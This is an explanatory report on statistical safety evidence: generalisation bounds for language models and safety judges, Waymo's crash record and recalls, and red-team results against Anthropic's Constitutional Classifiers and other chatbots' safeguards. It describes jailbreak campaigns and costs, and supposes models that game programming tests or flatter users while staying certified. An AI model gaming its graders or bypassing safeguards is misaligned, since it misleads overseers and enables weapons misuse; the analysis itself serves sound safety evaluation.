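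Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first informative bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. Their networks sorted handwritten digits into two classes. The bounds applied to networks whose weights vary randomly each time they run. They were 16–22% for the error, compared with about 3% from held-out data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, extended the approach to language models with more than 800 million parameters by training them in a form that compresses well. They treated whole documents as the independent examples because the words within a document depend on one another. The version of GPT-2 with the best bound was compressed so severely that it wrote text such as "th he the startedt at its". A follow-up,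 *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), derived bounds for single tokens. These need less compression, so the paper could obtain them for models that write readable text.

### A model update smaller than a kilobyte

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems and a program checks its answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) gave the first informative generalisation bounds for language models with billions of parameters trained this way, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They used Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and turning questions into SQL database queries.

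The original model was fixed before training, so the bound only has to pay for the update to its weights. Zhu and colleagues made the update small in three steps:

1. They trained a "teacher" with LoRA, a standard method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a smaller set of added parameters.
2. They trained a "student" to imitate the teacher. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided feedback on every token. At each of 249 places in the network, the student could adjust only 16 numbers. Fixed matrices, which anyone can rebuild from the original weights and a known random seed, turn these numbers into a change to the full weights.
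3. They rounded each of the resulting 3,984 numbers to one of five levels and compressed the list. For programming, more than 80% of the numbers fell on a single level near zero, so each took less than one bit on average.

The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the same few parameters directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the bounds by 15% on average.

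A language model's answers are random, which the basic theorem does not allow for. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers that select each token as part of the input, so that the answer becomes a fixed function of the prompt and those numbers. With C for the size of the update in bits, m for the number of problems and s for the number of answers per problem, the bound is

true accuracy ≥ observed accuracy − (1 + 1/√s) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / 2m) − √(ln(3/δ) / 2m₀).

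The formula includes the last term because the researchers measured accuracy on a random sample of m₀ = 4,096 of the problems, with 64 answers to each. The table shows the formula's margin at 95% confidence.

| Task | Problems | Size of update | Margin below observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
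| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Text to SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The certified accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, so the students had learned something that carries over to new problems of the same kind.

A test set would have shown this more easily. The two training stages each ran for 200 steps of 64 problems, so the final mathematics student learned from at most 25,600 of the 456,285 problems. Testing it on 4,096 of the others would have given a margin of 1.9 points, which is less than the 2.2 points that the last term of the formula adds by itself.

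The bound also covers only the student, so a company that deployed the more accurate teacher would have no certificate for it. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that compression bounds in general certify a modified model without establishing how it relates to the original. They instead divide the space of possible inputs into regions and calculate a bound from the number of training examples in each. This works for unaltered image classifiers with up to 600 million parameters. For one classifier with an error of 20% on validation data, the bound was 30%.

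Like other statistical bounds, this one holds only if new problems come from the same source as the old ones. Zhu and colleagues also tested each student on the other three tasks, using fresh labelled problems. The mathematics student's certified accuracy on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy, but the SQL student's certified accuracy on mathematics was 4 points below the original model's. The researchers have not shown that such small updates would work for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

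### Certified judges

Lamb and colleagues applied the same approach to models that judge whether a text is safe. They fine-tuned five existing safety filters, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on human labels. Their smallest updates adjust one number in each layer. For a filter with 32 layers, storing these numbers at two bits each takes 64 bits and their shared scale takes another 16, so the update takes 10 bytes plus a few bits of overhead. The table gives the range over the five filters for updates with one to four numbers per layer. The bounds hold with 95% confidence.

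| Data | Training examples | Error on test data | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning produced more accurate judges, with errors of about 14% on BeaverTails, but every bound for them was 100%. Their updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to encode, and the PAC-Bayes formula adds a margin of about 96 percentage points for even the smallest. Anyone who required a bound below 100% would therefore have to choose a less accurate judge.

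BeaverTails contains answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, so bounds computed from it do not apply to a judge that monitors a newer chatbot, or even Alpaca-7B with a new system prompt.

Overall error is also the wrong measure for some uses. If 10% of answers are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe has an overall error of only 10% but misses every harmful answer. Correcting a chatbot's sampled failure rate requires a bound on the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, and these certificates do not provide that bound.

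### A certificate about the grader's score

For alignment, the main weakness of all these theorems is that they concern the measured reward. They hold for any bounded score, whether or not it reflects what the designers wanted. This generality let Zhu and colleagues train with three levels of reward in the SQL task and certify plain accuracy instead.

Let r be 1 if the grader accepts an answer and q be 1 if the model really did the task. Then

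P(q = 1) ≥ P(r = 1) − P(r = 1 and q = 0).

A generalisation bound limits the first term on the right but not the second. Suppose a model passes the tests on 80% of programming problems, and the bound guarantees a pass rate of at least 72% on new ones. If half of its passing programs recognise the tests and print the expected results, the model solves only 40% of the problems. The 72% guarantee still holds, because it covers how often programs pass the tests, whether they solve the problems or game the tests.

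The SQL grader in these experiments accepts any query that returns the same result as the reference query, so a wrong query can pass if the two agree on that database. The mathematics grader checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning can pass if the answer is right. Nothing suggests that the students exploited these gaps, but the bounds would look the same if they had.

In CoinRun, the reward was right and the agent failed only when the coin moved. Here the gap between reward and task can do harm even if the problems always come from the same source. More training problems would not help, because they would only make the estimate of r more precise. A shorter update would not help either, because one trick that fools every test might take fewer bits to store than the ability to program. People have to measure q directly. If they read 300 randomly chosen passing programs and find no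 cheating, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of passes are cheats. Combined with the 72% bound, this gives a true success rate of at least 71%, with 90% confidence, provided that the readers would recognise a cheat.

A small update is not evidence of harmless goals either. An update of less than a kilobyte raised accuracy on SQL by more than 50 points, presumably because the original model already had most of the ability. A similar update could also bring out an unwanted tendency. Any tendency already in the original model adds nothing to KL, because the prior is defined relative to that model.

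### When the grader learns from the same data

Programs can check sums and run tests, but they cannot tell whether an answer is honest or kind, so developers usually train another model to imitate human judgements of such properties. According to the abstract of *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, learned evaluators and inferred feedback can introduce dependencies that violate the assumptions of a certificate's proof. A system may then appear certified while still breaking its safety constraints. The paper also derives conditions under which a certificate is valid again.

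Suppose, for example, that people label 10,000 conversations and a developer trains a grader on them. The grader agrees with the labels on 99% of those conversations but on only 85% of new ones. The developer then trains a chatbot against the grader and calculates a PAC-Bayes bound from the grader's scores on the same 10,000 prompts. The proof assumes that each score is an independent draw from the scores the chatbot would get in use. But every score depends on all 10,000 conversations through the grader, which may score familiar prompts differently from new ones. The KL term includes the bits that the chatbot's update took from the data but not those that the grader took. Including both would make the bound vacuous for a grader of ordinary size.

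The simplest remedy is to finish the grader first and then draw a new sample for the certificate. *ProxyGuard* (2026), which deals with proxies for real data, states a similar rule that the final sample must not be used to build the proxy, fit the model, set thresholds or choose the requirements.

Independence makes the bound on the grader's score valid, but a claim about human judgements also needs new human labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which certifies language models using imperfect judges, warns that its certificates inherit any bias in the human labels used for calibration, and that statistical validity is not the same as moral correctness. For example, if the labellers preferred flattering answers, a chatbot could receive a valid certificate by flattering its users.

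## Waymo's driving record

Sampled prompts and training problems may not resemble real use. A record of a system in service avoids this problem, at least for conditions in which the system has already operated. The largest such public record for a learned system comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. In its Safety Impact data, Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

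### Building the human benchmark

US regulators require Waymo to report even minor crashes. Human drivers report far fewer, so the company had to make the two sets of data comparable. It started from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then made three main adjustments:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to match. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.
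- Crashes are more common in dense districts. Waymo weighted the human rate in each part of a city by the miles its own cars drove there.
- The average reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Waymo therefore counted crashed vehicles per mile on the human side, since it counts every crash that involves one of its own cars.

The Waymo and human crash counts both include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

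The table shows the three main outcomes. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

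Waymo's own intervals for the reductions use the Clopper-Pearson method. Suppose its cars crash at c times the human rate and drive m miles, while people drive M miles. Each crash in the combined data then has a probability of

cm / (cm + M)

of being one of Waymo's, so a bound on Waymo's share of the crashes gives a bound on c. People drive billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's small number of crashes. The intervals don't cover errors in the benchmark itself, such as a wrong estimate of unreported crashes.

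The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, adjusted for unreported crashes by removing Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported, instead of raising the human rate. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

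The results differ more for individual cities. IIHS found a 35% reduction in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting by district may also explain part of the gap. IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish their mileage.

A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined insurance claims over more than 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. The cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

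### Deaths

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all.

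Waymo's total is now very close to 275 million miles, but the company says this is still too few for a meaningful comparison of deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. It lists three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three confirmed crashes were fatal, though the category leaves out any crash for which Waymo could not get the police report in time. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths.

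| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles (95% confidence) | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing that Waymo's death rate is below the national rate. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets, because it includes freeways, country roads, lorries and motorcycles. It measures deaths per mile, whereas Waymo counts the crashes its cars are involved in.

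However, the fleet may soon have driven enough miles to answer the question. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that it had driven 170.7 million miles in four of the five areas by December 2025. The fleet added more than 90 million in the next six months, and at that pace it will reach 578 million in early 2028. If its true death rate is a fifth of the national one, there is about an 87% chance that it will have had no more than two deaths by then, which would be few enough to show that it is safer.

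More important for regulators, Kalra and Paddock were right that developers could not use test-driving to show that their cars were safe, as measured by deaths, before putting them into public use. Waymo collected nearly all of its miles after it began driving without anyone at the wheel, so passengers and other road users bore any risk while the evidence accumulated.

### Failure rates too low to test

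Butler and Finelli made the general argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, as did Littlewood and Strigini in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A common limit for aircraft, cited by He, Fan and colleagues in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), is 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. Showing with 95% confidence that this limit is met takes three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340 years of nonstop flying by a thousand aircraft.

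Butler and Finelli also rejected combining separately written programs as a way to reduce testing. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours, and did so independently, a system that failed only when both did would be extremely reliable. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that their programs fail independently would take as much testing as measuring the combined system directly.

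Littlewood and Strigini showed how little can be predicted from a clean record. Suppose someone has no idea of the failure rate at the start, and so treats all rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). The probability of a second failure-free period as long as the first is therefore only 50%.

At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is roughly 270 times the aircraft limit, so a fleet of thousands of cars may be enough to test whether self-driving cars match the human rate.

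One reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Engineers have design analyses, simulations and closed-course tests, and they can combine these with the record. Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers later developed a cautious way of doing so, called conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate H. The method assumes the worst about everything else: that the rate is exactly H/10 if the engineers are right, and just above H if they are wrong. After n miles without a death, the odds that they are right are

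9 × exp(0.9Hn) to 1.

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. (This 95% is a degree of belief, not a confidence level.)

The reduction in required miles depends entirely on the initial confidence of 90%. At 50%, the method needs 300 million miles, more than the ordinary rule requires. Waymo's prior evidence includes a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but He et al. warn that differences between a simulator and the real world can lead to serious underestimates of risk.

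The serious-injury crashes are probably better evidence. If Waymo's serious crashes are as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers, a 95% reduction in serious crashes implies a similar reduction in deaths. That assumption is uncertain because Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up almost half of their total.

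### New cities

Rates of injury crashes differ widely between cities, mostly because human drivers do.

| Area | Waymo miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
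| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |

San Francisco accounts for nearly 60% of the injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided, so the overall figure of 82% is a poor forecast for a city with safer drivers. The cars' own injury-crash rate varies much less from city to city, which is a good sign for similar cities. But none of the five cities gets much snow, so the record provides almost no evidence about driving in it.

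Evidence on serious crashes also takes time to build up in a new city. Waymo reports 100% fewer of them than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance. Average drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

### Freeway closures

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

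These events do not contradict the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets. Waymo says it had too few freeway miles for a comparison. A freeway crash rate would probably not have revealed the problem, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, even though a car driving at speed among construction workers could easily kill someone.

A simple list of incidents was a much better warning. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counts 13 incidents before the company recalled its cars in June, with six in Phoenix in April and seven around San Francisco on a single day in May. The Phoenix incidents happened on two days, according to the recall filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, so all 13 happened on three days.

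This clustering weakens any statistical bound that treats crashes or miles as independent. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, whereas one person overlooking a closure sign doesn't usually make the next driver overlook it. A hundred such cars passing one closure therefore provide little more evidence than one car.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second resembles the problem in CoinRun, because on an open road a car that puts too much weight on other hazards may drive exactly like one with the right priorities. Millions of ordinary miles might therefore not reveal the difference.

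### Software updates

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because separating them by version would leave too few crashes to compare. The combined record is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect on road safety, but it may not reflect the safety of the current version, which is the only one passengers now ride with.

A new version can quickly build its own record on common outcomes. The fleet drives about 16 million miles a month. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their past rate, about 11. A month would be enough to notice that an update had made the cars as dangerous as human drivers. But even at the national human rate, the same distance would produce only 0.17 deaths, so a month without a death is almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

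In estimating the rate of deaths, miles driven before an update can count only as prior evidence, discounted for the chance that the update made something worse. That chance is hard to estimate for a learned system because retraining can have side effects. Waymo tests each release against its own acceptance criteria before using it on the road.

An update may also fail to fix the problem it was meant to fix. On 16 June, Waymo began installing software to avoid closed construction zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the recall notice. Cars still entered another closure in November. NHTSA is also investigating whether a late-2025 update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's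 *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

In November, Waymo issued a new recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy. California will keep its ban until the company demonstrates an effective correction, and more miles on open roads would add little evidence of one. To show with 95% confidence that a new version enters fewer than 1% of closures, Waymo would have to test it without failure at about 300 different closures, chosen at random from those its cars are likely to meet.

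## Red-team testing of a language model's safeguards

People who want dangerous help from a chatbot keep looking for prompts that get past its safeguards. Developers try to find such prompts first by inviting or paying people to attack the system, a practice called red-teaming. One of the best-documented cases is Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples that another model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

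The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single way past the safeguards that works on nearly every forbidden question in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider this the main danger because an untrained person would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions to build a weapon.

### The first two rounds

Anthropic has since replaced the classifiers tested in both early rounds. In the first round, the company invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on their own reports and may be too high.

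All participants had the same ten questions and could earn up to $15,000. The researchers scored each answer against a checklist of technical details and counted it as a success if it scored at least half as much as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

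That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public trial with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, over more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions until the last two days, when four participants did, one of whom had a universal jailbreak.

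In the public trial, an automatic grader immediately showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough. In the other round, most invited participants got feedback only after submitting a report, and could then try once more. A real attacker would get neither kind of feedback.

The results are also less contradictory than they look. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate per hour of searching. After 4,720 hours without one, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit on that rate of one per 1,600 hours, with 95% confidence. At that limit, people would find about two in 3,700 hours, and they found one in the public trial.

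The rate of successes was probably not constant. If successes had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four coming in the last two would have been below 1%. Participants had to get through eight levels, which took time, and on the third day Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. People learn as they search and try harder when there is more to win, so hours of searching are not like random draws.

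### The current classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design, which judges each question and answer together rather than separately. A check on the chatbot's internal activations, which uses very little compute, covers all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The table compares this system with earlier ones. An attack is "high-risk" if it succeeds on more than five of eight questions and universal if it succeeds on all eight. Success again means getting an answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's.

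| System | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk attacks found | Universal jailbreaks found | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Current version, guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

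The red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the current version, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues call this version the most robust of the four, but the numbers are too small to be sure. If attacks were found at the same rate as on the oldest system, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of producing no more than one. The company also changed the questions and the rewards between campaigns.

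The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but that does not show that none exist. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic also uses classifiers to guard Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and these classifiers cover cyberattacks as well. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still knew of none on 30 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

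### What an unsuccessful search permits

A successful attack proves that the tested version can fail in that way, provided the grader judged the answers correctly. If the testers find no successful attack, this suggests only that people with similar skill, time and access are unlikely to succeed against that version. The same limit applies when auditors search a model for hidden goals and find none.

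Neither result shows how often the safeguards fail in use, because the testers did not sample their prompts from real traffic. They found 0.005 high-risk attacks per thousand attempts against the current classifiers, but this rate measures how hard the attack was to discover, and someone who copies a working attack may succeed nearly every time.

Red-team testing also evaluates the chatbot and its classifiers together. A classifier can block a harmful answer that the chatbot would otherwise have given, so a clean record is almost no evidence about the chatbot's goals.

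### Hours and dollars

If skilled attackers eventually break every system, the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness that got one system to help with biological weapons. The same task took more than seven hours on another system, released six months later, and required a new jailbreak.

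This is real progress, but uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in 2026 the institute's red team, which Davies leads, took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

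The time to first failure depends on who is searching. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but a novice who finds a finished attack online may need only minutes. Luck also matters because there were only one or two attempts per system, and the institute's figures don't include an estimate of how much the time would vary between experts.

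FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures cost with a more standard procedure. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, then 500 that experts had assembled. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

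| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, out of 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Finding no universal attacks gives a statistical bound here, because the researchers drew attacks at random from a defined pool. If every combination was equally likely to be drawn, at most 0.3% of the pool is universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, with 95% confidence. The pool could still contain up to about 300,000 universal attacks. The bound applies only to an attacker who picks at random. Expert guidance raised the share of universal attacks on Grok 4.5 from 6% to 77%, so modest skill can help an attacker more than many attempts.

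The attack pool excludes attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are often the most powerful. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards held in this test, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that a clean result does not certify a model as secure. The dollar figures are the cost of searching with FAR.AI's tools, and someone with better tools might pay much less.

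### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts before release, and users may then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting failures that appear only at the larger scale. A model's answers to the same query vary from run to run, so each query x has a probability p(x) of producing a harmful answer, even if it has never produced one. The method uses these probabilities instead of counting failures.

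Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. This serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries. The researchers convert each p(x) into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. The theory of extreme values suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero.

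They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test set. Setting the left side to ln(1/n) gives the score that one query in n exceeds, −(ln n + b)/a. Converted back into a probability, this becomes a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C n^(1/a), where C = e^(b/a).

For example, suppose the worst query in a hundred has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a one in 10⁴ chance. The tenfold increase in queries cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase again cuts it by a third, to 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2. The worst query in a million would then produce a harmful answer about 6.5% of the time, although no tested query came close to that rate.

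To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they calculated the probability that a Claude model would give one particular harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

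The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

One exact answer poorly represents all harmful ones, so the researchers ran a smaller test. They sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would produce the term in more than half of its answers. They also forecast how often system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of five percentage points. However, a model's choices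 in such questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

Many small risks can add up even if no query is especially dangerous. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 39%. The general formula is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the related probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds a chosen level of risk τ:

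1 − P(p ≤ τ)ⁿ.

If τ is set at Q(n), the chance that the worst of n queries exceeds it is about 63% for large n. Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would therefore be too low more often than not, and a developer who wants a cautious limit would need to set it above Q(n). The formula also assumes independent queries, but the paper's forecasts were tested on 309 questions with 25 rewordings of each.

These forecasts are extrapolations with no stated confidence level, unlike a Clopper-Pearson bound. They also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their queries in response to the model.

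### When the attackers change

For a safeguard, distribution shift often means a change in the attackers or their tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An estimate of seven expert hours from the year before does not apply to an attacker with such a tool. Some participants in the first Constitutional Classifiers round used other language models to help develop attacks, so stronger models could also improve every attacker's skill at once.

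Attackers can also search for longer than red-teamers do. The public trial would have been a complete success for the classifiers if it had ended after five days. A company's product may be available for months, and a criminal group or a government can spend far more than the 1,736 hours that red-teamers spent on the current classifiers.

Developers can watch for accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers, and they can block a new attack once they know about it. Anthropic did neither in the public trial, because it wanted participants to attack a fixed target. A real attacker would have to find a jailbreak without being noticed and use it before the company responded.

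Repairing a safeguard also changes the system that people tested. Anthropic altered Fable 5's biology classifier after release so that it would block fewer harmless requests, which may also have changed which harmful requests get past it. Timm and colleagues found that xAI's move from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 removed all ten universal biological jailbreaks found with expert guidance, but left as many or more in the other four fields. Test results for an old version are useful mainly as a list of attacks to try on the new one.

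### Standards and surprises

Critics say that red-teaming lacks standards, and the tests of these classifiers support that criticism. Sharma and colleagues counted an attack as universal only if it succeeded on all ten questions. FAR.AI's threshold is 75% of requests, so some of the nine reports of success on more than six questions might have met it. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected at the time that an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps.

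Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, however, and an attacker could look up the missing ones elsewhere.

Disagreement about how severe a jailbreak is can have serious consequences. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In another dispute that month, a hacker claimed to have got sensitive information from Fable 5, and Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak.

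Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale for rating cyber jailbreaks by how much they let someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to discover. A shared scale would help, but a company that grades attacks on its own product has an obvious interest in low scores.

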